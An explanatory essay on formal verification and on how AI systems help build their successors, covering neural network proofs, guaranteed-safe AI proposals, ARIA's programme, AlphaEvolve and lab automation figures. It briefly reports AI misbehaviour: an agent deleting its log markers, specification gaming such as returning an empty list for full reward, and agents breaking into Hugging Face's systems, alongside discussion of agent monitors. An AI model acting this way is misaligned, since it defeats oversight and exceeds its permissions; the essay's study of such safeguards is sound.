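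Sumner reports that Claude Code has used the Rust version since June and that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) checked his own copy and found the names of 563 Rust source files. So an AI system rewrote part of the software it runs on, and its developers accepted the result based on tests and reviews, many of them by the same model. This will probably remain the normal procedure for software of this size for some time.

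### Verifying the software that trains models

Some of the software used to train AI models is easier to specify than a JavaScript runtime. These are properties that a proof could cover, with some that it would leave open:

| Part | What a proof could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | The machine code does what the source code says | Whether the source code is right |
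| Numerical kernel | It computes the same function as a simple reference version | Speed, and usually rounding |
| Data shuffler | Every example appears as often as before | Whether the data are any good |
| Saving and loading | A reloaded model has exactly the saved weights | Whether the model is worth keeping |
| Access control | An agent can't change its logs or tests | How it uses the access it has |

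The data shuffler needs only the second half of the sorting specification, the part about counts.

There is independent evidence that such proofs work for compilers. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof of correctness. The seL4 website quotes a study in which researchers used random programs to look for bugs in C compilers. As of early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler they had tested that they could not find generating incorrect code, after about six years of processor time. Compilers for machine learning have to produce code for graphics processors and raise further problems, but their specification has the same form.

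Volta, the equivalence checker for kernels, already covers part of the second row, for fixed input sizes and exact numbers. Kernels are a good target because a slow, simple version usually exists and can serve as the specification. Developers would still have to measure speed, because an easy way to get a proof is to write slower code, as the agents in *Vero* showed.

The xv6 theorem includes a form of access control. A user can run an unverified program in a sandbox, and the theorem guarantees that the program can't modify any files except those it was given access to when it started. This kind of guarantee could have stopped the agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine from deleting its log markers, provided that a program outside the sandbox wrote the log. The operating systems that companies use for training are far larger than xv6, so a small verified layer beneath or around them is more realistic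 than a proof of the whole system.

Proofs could also affect what a successor learns. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) proposes rewarding coding agents during training for programs that pass verification. An agent might then exploit a bug in the solver that the verifier relies on. To prevent this, AI agents built verified programs that check the solver's evidence for each answer, and one of these is as fast as the fastest unverified checker of its kind. For the Rust packages tested, users of Verus no longer have to trust the solver Z3. According to the paper, the specifications and the ordinary code that protects them are the weaker link. For example, an agent trained on a specification that requires only ascending order could earn the full reward by writing a program that always returns an empty list.

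## Proposals to prove that a neural network is safe

Xv6 and the projects in *Vero* consist of code that someone wrote line by line, but much of what a successor does will depend on network weights produced by training. Developers who want a guarantee can try to prove something about the network directly, or design the whole system so that its safety depends on simpler parts.

### Carrying bounds through the layers

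A trained network is a fixed formula, so it is possible to prove things about it. The usual method starts with a range of inputs and works out, layer by layer, a range that must contain the outputs. Suppose a tiny network reads a sensor value $x$ between 0 and 1 and uses two neurons to compute a motor command $y$:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,2x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,2x-1), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

The requirement is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. The simplest approach bounds each neuron separately. Here $h_1$ lies between 0 and 2, and $h_2$ lies between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between $0-1=-1$ and $2-0=2$. An upper bound of 2 doesn't prove that the requirement holds. The bound is too high because this approach ignores the fact that both neurons depend on the same $x$. The value of $h_1$ reaches 2 only when $x$ is 1, and then $h_2$ is 1 rather than 0.

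Better verifiers carry straight-line formulas through the network as well as ranges. Since $x$ is never negative, $h_1$ is exactly $2x$. And since $\max(0,z)$ is never less than $z$, $h_2$ is at least $2x-1$. Therefore

$$y \le 2x - (2x-1) = 1$$

for every $x$ in the range, which proves the requirement.

In larger networks the straight lines leave gaps too, so the verifier splits the problem into cases, depending on whether a neuron is on or off. In the example, $h_2$ is off when $x$ is at most 0.5, which gives $y = 2x$. When $x$ is above 0.5, $h_2$ is on and $y$ is 1. Each case is simple, but the number of cases can double with every neuron whose state is uncertain. 300 such neurons could produce $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$. Good verifiers avoid checking most of them individually by finding bounds that settle many cases at once.

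Researchers compare their verifiers every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. One of its standard benchmarks is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. A typical property to prove is that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The competition has also used VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but there the verifier only has to show that tiny changes to the pixels of one picture can't change its label. Such a proof doesn't show that the label is correct, and it applies only to that picture.

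Size is one obstacle to proving that a language model is safe, since the largest models have at least a thousand times as many weights as VGG-16. Another is that nobody has a formula for "this answer is harmless" to replace $y \le 1.5$.

### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Running a network on every possible input would prove how accurate it is. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for shorter proofs. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read a few numbers and return the largest. These transformers had a single attention layer and little else. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are $64^4$, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. A language model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{4699}$ possible inputs.

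The small transformers attend more to larger numbers and then copy the number they attend to most. A proof can use this by checking how much more the network attends to a larger number than to a smaller one, checking separately that copying works, and combining the worst results of the two checks. This takes fewer steps than running every input. However, the two worst cases may never occur together, as happened with the simple bounds on $h_1$ and $h_2$, and then the proven accuracy is lower than the true accuracy.

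Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways to construct such proofs on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs generally required a better understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations of what the network did brought the proven accuracy closer to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a test for explanations of networks. If an explanation leaves out something important, the bound on accuracy will be poor or the proof will be long.

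The main obstacle for Gross and colleagues was what they call "compounding structureless errors". An explanation never accounts for every detail of the weights, and a proof has to allow for the worst case in the rest. Suppose 100 leftover terms can each change a result by up to 0.1 in either direction. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically 1 or less, but a worst-case proof has to allow for a total of 10. In a network with many layers, these allowances can grow until the bound no longer rules anything out. Gross and colleagues suggest that later work might replace worst-case bounds with estimates of the typical case, which would weaken the guarantee.

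In a 2024 follow-up, Wilson Wu, Gross and others studied small networks that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the ways of reordering five objects. For 45 percent of the networks, their method proved that accuracy was at least 95 percent, and it took about 30 percent as long as trying every input. This is progress, but only on a problem where trying every input was already possible.

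Gross also co-wrote Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), which reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Proofs about ordinary software have thus advanced much faster than proofs about neural networks, even though some of the same people work on both.

### Replacing the network with proven code

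In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose to avoid the problem by not deploying the network at all. AI systems would first discover useful knowledge and algorithms, probably with neural networks. They would then rewrite these as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. George Necula introduced proof-carrying code in the 1990s for much simpler properties. Computer hardware would run a powerful program only if it had a valid proof. People would keep control of the specification, with help from AI. AI systems could write the code and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof. This checker can be tiny. The one for the proof language Metamath has about 300 lines of Python.

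The same kind of check would apply to physical devices. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory, and spread it with drones. Under the proposal, the design program, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety before operating, so the attack could fail at any of these stages.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect the deployed programs to contain no neural networks, which they acknowledge is controversial. They argue that networks are good at learning because small changes to the weights change the error smoothly, making it easy to see how to improve. Once a network has learned something, they see no reason why ordinary software couldn't do the same job just as efficiently. That is true of addition modulo 113, but nobody has shown it for recognising palm trees or writing a summary. They also concede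 that an AI system may need to be as capable as a human before it can turn everything it has learned into code. If so, the system they want to make safe would already exist before its knowledge could be fully converted.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AI. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Because a computer has a finite number of states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. This is correct for a computer on its own, because a list of everything it can do would count as a proof. But a machine with just 1,000 bits of memory has about $10^{301}$ states, so the shortest proof that a program is safe can be too long for anyone to write down. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that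 there is a way to attack the program.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader plan that allows the AI system to remain a network that nobody understands. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In the plan, a world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification in that model.

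For each part, Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety they would provide if they worked. These are some of the levels:

| Part | Low | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can read | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the proof covers every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 1: the impressions of human judges | 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything people want, in every situation |
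| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: tests that would cover every input if they ran forever | 10: a proven limit on the risk, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They want a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, when the developers stop testing, they know how much their tests have left uncovered. At level 9, they have a proven upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero.

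A high level in one part doesn't make up for a low level in another. A level 10 proof with a level 1 world model shows only that the AI system behaves safely in a simulator that may be wrong. The right level also depends on the task. A developer might use a level 5 model for a car's sensors but could not model pedestrians as rigorously.

AI systems would also do much of the formal work in these proposals. Language models could write world models as probabilistic programs, as Gemini did with the rules of card games in Python. They could also suggest and criticise specifications. For the proofs, Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI system that trains only on mathematics and computer science and interacts only with a theorem prover. They expect this system to be fairly safe because it would know little about the outside world and have no way to act on it.

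Since the network can stay unreadable, the verifier may check each output rather than the whole network. *Designing Decision-Making Systems to Help Trust Their Answers* compares this to a tax return, which shows the calculations behind the amount owed, so an auditor needs to look at only a small part of the tax code. Showing that one answer is right is usually much easier than showing that every answer will be. However, the system sometimes has no valid answer to give. A chatbot can then apologise, but an aircraft in bad weather can't stop and wait. For such cases, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a backup controller with fewer guarantees, which takes over when a monitor detects that the assumptions no longer hold.

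### Dickson's objections

In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to symbols, while the worst dangers of AI are physical. He thought people could at best obtain guarantees about rough approximations of the physical world, and only for short periods. He also argued that most of the threats that matter are too complex to model, and that nobody can measure the present state of the world precisely enough for such a model.

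For example, to prove that the DNA synthesiser will never produce anything harmful to people, someone would need a model of how any possible molecule affects the human body. Dalrymple and colleagues grant that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells that nobody can derive from physics. It is much easier to prove that a machine will never produce any sequence on a fixed list of known pathogens, but that proof doesn't cover new pathogens, which an advanced AI system might design.

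Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), raised a related worry that a safety proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. This seems less serious because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, current theories are very accurate under ordinary conditions, and the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions.

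They have three replies to the more general claim that the world is too complex. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, then a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for $n$ steps with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

For a controller that acts once a second, with a one-in-a-million chance of error per step, this is about 92 percent after a day and practically zero after a year. Many errors in a model would do no harm, so the real risk could be far lower, but the proof alone wouldn't show that. In this respect the formula supports Dickson's point about short periods.

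A model can also allow for anything people might do instead of predicting what they will do. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs two seconds to stop, and pedestrians move at up to 2 metres per second. A pedestrian could cover 4 metres before the car stops. If the car slows down in time whenever someone ahead is within 4 metres of its path, it can be safe however that person moves. But it would crawl along every busy street.

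Their next reply is that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires an accurate model of the world, so accurate models are possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a dangerous system needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan a system might choose. The dangerous system's model might also consist of weights that nobody can audit.

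Finally, they point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is their best reply, though it is a better argument for careful modelling than for calling safety "guaranteed".

Dickson also doubted that AI would help much with verification until it was too late. Later work has weakened this objection more than his others. In *AlphaProof Code* (November 2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues reported that AI agents had written about 6.5 million lines of checked proof for the security library of the messaging app Signal. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of definitions and specifications that people still have to trust. This work only concerns software, so it doesn't answer his objections about the physical world.

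### What became of ARIA's programme

The largest attempt to put the plan into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple directed it from its start in 2024. It aimed to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings with mathematical guarantees. Success would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a verified system that checks what the AI proposes to do. In April 2025, the University of Oxford reported that nine UK teams would work on applications (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*).

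In November 2025, the agency cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have selected none of the applicants, because he now expected ordinary frontier models to gain most of the necessary abilities soon anyway. The agency moved £18 million from this work to the tools for writing and checking proofs.

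It then dropped a planned second round of funding for systems that control physical processes. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the round was meant to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general chat interface, on the assumption that companies might not make high-risk models openly available. By then, companies had made such models openly available. It let the first-round projects finish. One of them, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of those supply chains.

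Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and he has become a technical adviser. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and she concentrates on making society more resilient to attacks. By December, the agency was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and on protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. According to Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, teams work in eight-week sprints, and after each one an independent group tries to break what they have built. Her suggested targets included proof checkers and the software that companies use to train and test AI models.

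The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its toolkit is still under development. It has moved from proving that AI systems are safe to having AI systems prove that other software is safe. It attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the lack of international agreement, not to a discovery that the original guarantees were impossible. But because most of its applied funding now goes to cybersecurity, it will produce less evidence about whether those guarantees were possible.

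### Restricting how a successor is built

People who build secure systems usually restrict how programmers may write code so that certain errors can't occur, instead of trying to prove an arbitrary program safe. For example, Bun moved to Rust, whose compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory. *Designing Decision-Making Systems to Help Trust Their Answers* applies the same reasoning to AI. Ordinary training doesn't aim for any particular structure in the weights, so researchers have to look for structure afterwards, and may not find enough to support a proof.

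Developers can restrict a network during training, for example by limiting how much each layer may magnify a difference between two inputs. If ten layers can each double the difference, a change of 0.01 in the input could change the output by about 10. If no layer may magnify it, the output changes by at most 0.01, and the proof takes one line whatever the weights are. The restriction limits what the network can learn, and networks trained to make such proofs possible have usually been less accurate than unrestricted ones.

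A developer can also train a controller together with a certificate, which is a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. The classic kind is a Lyapunov function, a number that measures how far a system is from where it should be and that falls at every step. Suppose a controller reduces the error $d$ in a room's temperature to $0.8d$ each minute. With $V = d^2$,

$$V_{\text{next}} = (0.8d)^2 = 0.64\,V$$

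so $V$ shrinks towards zero from any starting point, and the temperature settles. For a complicated machine, nobody may be able to write down a suitable $V$, but a second neural network can learn one. A verifier then has to confirm that the learned $V$ falls everywhere in the relevant range, which it can do by carrying bounds through both networks. Ammann considers such neural certificates promising for systems like power grids. Here both the controller and the evidence for its safety are learned, and only the check is formal.

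An AI system that designs its successor could use all of these methods and try thousands of designs to find one that was capable and easy to verify. Whether it would do so depends on how much capability it had to give up. The loss may be small for a controller with a few inputs and a clear safety limit, but no known restriction would give a useful guarantee about a general-purpose model's behaviour while keeping its abilities. The most likely compromise is an unrestricted network inside a verified shell that limits which files, machines and tools the network can reach.

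John Wentworth argued in 2022 that building the successor from logical rules would not make it easy to understand, because logical systems look readable mostly due to the names people give their symbols. A program runs the same if someone replaces "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings, so the names don't show what the symbols correspond to in the world. Working that out is the hard part of understanding any system, and Wentworth thinks it is just as hard for logic as for a neural network.

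*Designing Decision-Making Systems to Help Trust Their Answers* contains a joking set of rules for valuing AI start-ups. The paper uses them to show how easy such rules are to check, but they also illustrate the problem. One rule adds $5 million if a founder has worked at a major AI company. Another concludes that a person worked for a company if their LinkedIn profile says so. The program can show exactly how it arrived at its valuation, and every step will be valid. But "worked for" here means "claims on LinkedIn to have worked for", so a founder who lies can add $5 million to the valuation. A reader can spot this when there are two rules, but it would be much harder with a billion rules and symbols that an AI system invented for its own use.

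Wentworth's argument applies more to some proofs than others. A proof that a successor will never harm anyone depends on what the symbol for "harm" refers to in the world, but a proof that it can't write to a certain file depends only on the computer, where people designed what the symbols refer to.

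## How AI systems help build new models in the laboratories today

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of how their models help build new ones. In these accounts, the models mostly write code and run experiments, and people accept the results after tests and reviews. The results have exact guarantees only where someone could state precisely what the new code had to do.

### AlphaEvolve's loop

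AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models keep editing a program to raise its score. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that a person has to supply a working program, mark the parts that may change, and write an evaluation function that returns one or more numbers for any version. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It draws a parent program from a database, along with a few others for inspiration.
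2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt.
3. A language model (originally Gemini 2.0 Flash or Pro) replies with edits, each consisting of a piece of old code and its replacement.
4. The evaluation function scores the edited program.
5. If the program looks promising, it goes into the database and can become a parent.

Like the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones. The system runs new programs on small tests before large ones, so it wastes little computing time on broken code. This makes it practical to use around 100 hours of computation on a single candidate.

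Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with a program that currently trains an image classifier to 86.2 percent accuracy. The language model suggests adding layers and replacing the optimizer Adam with AdamW, and the evaluation function trains the new network and measures its accuracy. People can read the edit, but the edited program produces a block of weights. The only reason to keep the edit is a better score.

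Writing a good evaluation function can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### Data centres, kernels and a circuit

One of AlphaEvolve's first practical results was a formula for Borg, the program that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of processor time while it still has free memory, which then sits idle. Let $c$ be the processor time a job needs divided by what the machine has free, and $m$ the same ratio for memory. AlphaEvolve's formula is

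$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and Borg prefers machines with higher scores. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes. A machine with 4 processors and 8 gigabytes free has $c = m = 0.5$ and scores −3. One with 4 processors and 40 gigabytes free has $c = 0.5$ and $m = 0.1$, and scores −5.8. Borg picks the machine with 8 gigabytes, where the job uses up both resources evenly. On the other machine, it would leave 36 gigabytes with only 2 processors to use them.

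Google tested the formula in a simulator, then on recent data that AlphaEvolve hadn't seen, and then put it to use everywhere. It recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources. Novikov and colleagues write that they chose it over a network trained by reinforcement learning because engineers can read, debug and predict the formula and because it performed better, though they don't give the network's score.

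AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel for multiplying matrices that Google uses to train Gemini. Such kernels cut large matrices into tiles that fit into fast memory, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on details of the chip. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the size and improved it on half of the matrix shapes that users had needed. Google then tested the rule on the other half. The kernel became 23 percent faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. This implies that the kernel had taken up only about 5 percent of the training time. The time engineers save may matter more, since such tuning used to take months and now takes days.

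In another test, AlphaEvolve made a FlashAttention kernel 32 percent faster by editing the intermediate code that a compiler produces. Google compared each edited version with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

The circuit was part of one of Google's TPU chips. AlphaEvolve received the circuit's description in Verilog, a hardware design language, and removed some unnecessary bits. The change had to pass verification, and TPU designers also checked it. Novikov and colleagues don't name the verification methods, but chip companies often use equivalence checkers, which prove that two circuits compute the same function, so the verification may well have included a formal proof. The researchers also report that a later tool in the design process independently found the same saving.

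### What Google proved and what it measured

| Result | Why Google considers it correct | Why Google considers it better |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling formula | It only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job | Simulation, then measurements in data centres |
| Tile sizes | They don't change the mathematical operation | Timing on real chips |
| FlashAttention kernel | Random tests, then an analysis by experts | Timing |
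| TPU circuit | Verification and a check by designers | Fewer bits |
| Multiplying 4 × 4 matrices | Exact algebra | A count of multiplications |

Google didn't have to prove anything about AlphaEvolve's code for the formula and the tile sizes because it limited what the code could affect. A bad formula could waste machines but couldn't send a job to one that was too small. The final line that caps a motor command works the same way. Such a limit covers only the stated property. A different tile size, for example, can still change the order in which the chip adds numbers, and therefore the rounding.

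The matrix result is a theorem. A similar trick works for complex numbers. The product of $a+bi$ and $c+di$ is $(ac-bd) + (ad+bc)i$, which seems to need four multiplications. Three are enough, because

$$ad + bc = (a+b)(c+d) - ac - bd$$

and $ac$ and $bd$ are needed anyway. Anyone can check this by multiplying out the right-hand side. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen published a method that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found one with 48 that works for complex numbers. The search program it wrote uses ordinary numerical optimization, so its raw answers are only approximate. Google rounds each number to the nearest whole or half before checking it, so that the identity holds exactly.

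The new method needs about 12 percent fewer multiplications than Strassen's when applied repeatedly to matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. The faster Gemini kernel did not use this method; it kept the same operation and changed only the tiles. The gains in training were all measured, since proving them would have required a mathematical model of the chip's timing and of the jobs that Google's users would submit.

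Google Research's *AI as a research partner* similarly says that a mathematical result from an AI system needs either a proof that a computer can confirm or an expert to certify it.

### Later uses of AlphaEvolve

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next TPUs. The system also found better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, in two days instead of months, and reduced the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20 percent. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers and reports that the model also improved. These figures come from Google and its customers.

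Some independent evidence from outside Google indicates that the method works. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a similar open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve worked on programs that compute with encrypted data. Again, only correct programs could enter the database, where they were ranked by score.

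### Anthropic's figures

AlphaEvolve works on one well-defined program at a time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) covers the company's research as a whole. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it is measured in lines of code.

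Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it a program that trains a small model and asking it to make the program faster while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Real training code has less room for improvement, so these numbers are useful mainly for comparing models. The Gödel machine's proofs were best suited to changes like these, which speed up a program without changing its behaviour, but Anthropic relies on tests instead of proofs to accept them.

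In a more open-ended project, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings with each other. A method's score was the share of a performance gap it closed. Two researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

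Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how things had turned out, then compared that step with the researcher's. It rated Mythos Preview's step as better in 64 percent of these cases. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' steps as better only about 20 percent of the time. So Claude can often improve on a researcher's bad decision, but this doesn't show that it makes better decisions overall.

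In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, no human involvement. At AL3, the AI system does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leading" the work, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic rated the work from internal records such as Slack messages.

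These percentages don't translate directly into speed. In a poll in March, 130 of Anthropic's researchers gave a median estimate that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company still did not believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The two estimates can both be right. If AI makes half of the work four times as fast and leaves the rest as it was, the whole takes

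$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{5}{8}$$

of the original time, which is a speedup of only 1.6. Optimistic answers are another likely reason. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points to earlier research by METR, a group that tests AI systems, on how difficult it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also from September, announces that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work. This figure is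 based on running time and doesn't measure how much the agents achieve.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge how tasks turned out. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People still set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to train larger versions. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

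The companies produced all these figures themselves, partly by using their own models as judges. An AI company may want to look advanced to investors or frank about risks to governments, and outsiders can't easily tell how either motive affects the figures. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could check the index against the records behind it.

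### How the work gets accepted

Code and infrastructure made up the largest part of what OpenAI's agents wrote in January. By August they were also giving much more technical help and monitoring more training runs. In the project on weak supervisors, Claude agents designed the experiments themselves. A new model's weights still come from training, and none of these agents writes them directly.

An automated Claude reviewer reads each proposed change to Anthropic's code before it can merge. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Employees also review code, and Anthropic now calls this human review a bottleneck. OpenAI asks for evidence that finished models behaved well throughout training. It tightened this rule after its agents broke into the systems of the AI start-up Hugging Face in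 July 2026.

The companies also monitor agents as they work. Mint reports that a monitor checks every action by Anthropic's agents before it takes effect. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for automated review, and people look at around 50 of them. These monitors act as acceptance rules for single actions, and Anthropic describes no proof that they catch every dangerous action.

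Neither *When AI builds itself* nor *Research acceleration* mentions a proof assistant or a formal specification. This is fairly good evidence that these companies don't generally require proofs before accepting code. If they did, Anthropic would probably have mentioned proofs when it described slow human review as the bottleneck.

The fact that the two documents don't mention formal methods is weak evidence that nobody at these companies uses them. Both documents are meant to measure how much work AI systems do, and a team that verifies one compiler or one access rule wouldn't show up in such totals. OpenAI writes that it withholds some details to protect security and proprietary information, and these could include the tools it uses to build models. Engineers also use some formal tools, such as the Rust compiler, without calling them formal. Anthropic has already had Claude prove security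 properties of more than a hundred software libraries, so it could apply the same methods to its training software if it saw a reason to.

### What agents keep between sessions

A language model's weights normally stay the same while an agent uses it, so whatever the agent finds out during a session is lost unless something stores it. The simplest store is a text file, such as a log of failed experiments or a list of project instructions, which the agent reads at the start of the next session. Text can hold almost anything, but nothing checks it, and details are easy to miss in a long file, as happened with the agent's design document in the xv6 verification project.

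An agent can also save working code and call it later. Saved code is more reliable than a note on how to write it, because the agent can run the code to check that it still works. But code is a poor way to record that an idea failed, or why.

Knowledge graphs are closest to Cyc. They store facts as labelled links, such as

$$\text{kernel A} \;\xrightarrow{\;\text{faster than}\;}\; \text{kernel B}$$

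and a program can follow chains of links to reach new conclusions. Someone has to choose the labels, though, and deal with exceptions. If kernel A is faster only on small inputs, this link is wrong about as often as the rule that tires are black.

A vector store uses a trained network to turn each note into a list of numbers, placing notes with similar meanings close together. To find a note, the agent turns its question into a vector $q$ and looks for the notes $v$ with the largest

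$$\cos(q,v) = \frac{q\cdot v}{|q|\,|v|}$$

If $q = (0.8,\,0.6)$, a note with the vector $(0.6,\,0.8)$ scores 0.96 and one with the vector $(-0.6,\,0.8)$ scores 0. Vectors used in practice have hundreds or thousands of numbers. The agent usually gets back the original text of the note, so only the index is learned.

AlphaEvolve stores programs in its main database, and another database holds instructions that the language model has written for itself and that improve in the same way. Novikov and colleagues removed each database in turn and ran each version of the system three times. Without the stored programs, the language model had to start from the same initial program every time, and the results were clearly worse on both matrix multiplication and a geometry problem about packing spheres. Removing the stored instructions, which they tested only on matrices, also made the results worse.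 The Darwin Gödel Machine likewise made much less progress without its archive. Together, these results are good evidence that stored code helps an agent that works on one problem for a long time.

In Rodionov's experiments with unfamiliar games, writing a program reliably helped only when the agent also had to check it. Formal notation therefore seems to help when something automatically tests what the agent writes. None of these experiments included a knowledge graph or a vector store.

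### Drexler's shared vectors

Eric Drexler proposed another kind of store in a 2021 report, *QNRs: Toward Language for Intelligent Machines*. He considers ordinary language a poor medium for neural networks because its vocabulary is fixed and its grammar can express only some structures. His "quasilinguistic neural representations" are built out of parts, as sentences are, but they use learned vectors in place of words and a graph linking the vectors in place of grammar.

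If a finding is stored in a text file as "this kernel is faster on small inputs", the reader has to guess what "small" means. In Drexler's scheme, the same finding could be a graph with one vector for the kernel, one for the change in speed, and one for the kind of input. The last vector could represent a range of sizes and shapes for which English has no word. Since vectors can change gradually, training could adjust them to make the stored findings more useful. Drexler imagines AI systems translating much of the written literature into this form and then adding to it, so that many systems could search, compare and correct the same body of knowledge.

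This would literally be a hybrid, since the structure is explicit and the content is learned. Its advantage over keeping everything in a network's weights is that a system could find, replace or delete a single entry, and people could ask for a translation of it, though they would have to trust the translation. A proof checker couldn't do much with such an entry, because the checker's rules need symbols that are either the same or different, and two vectors can be 96 percent alike. Drexler discusses softer versions of logical matching, but those yield plausible conclusions rather than proofs.

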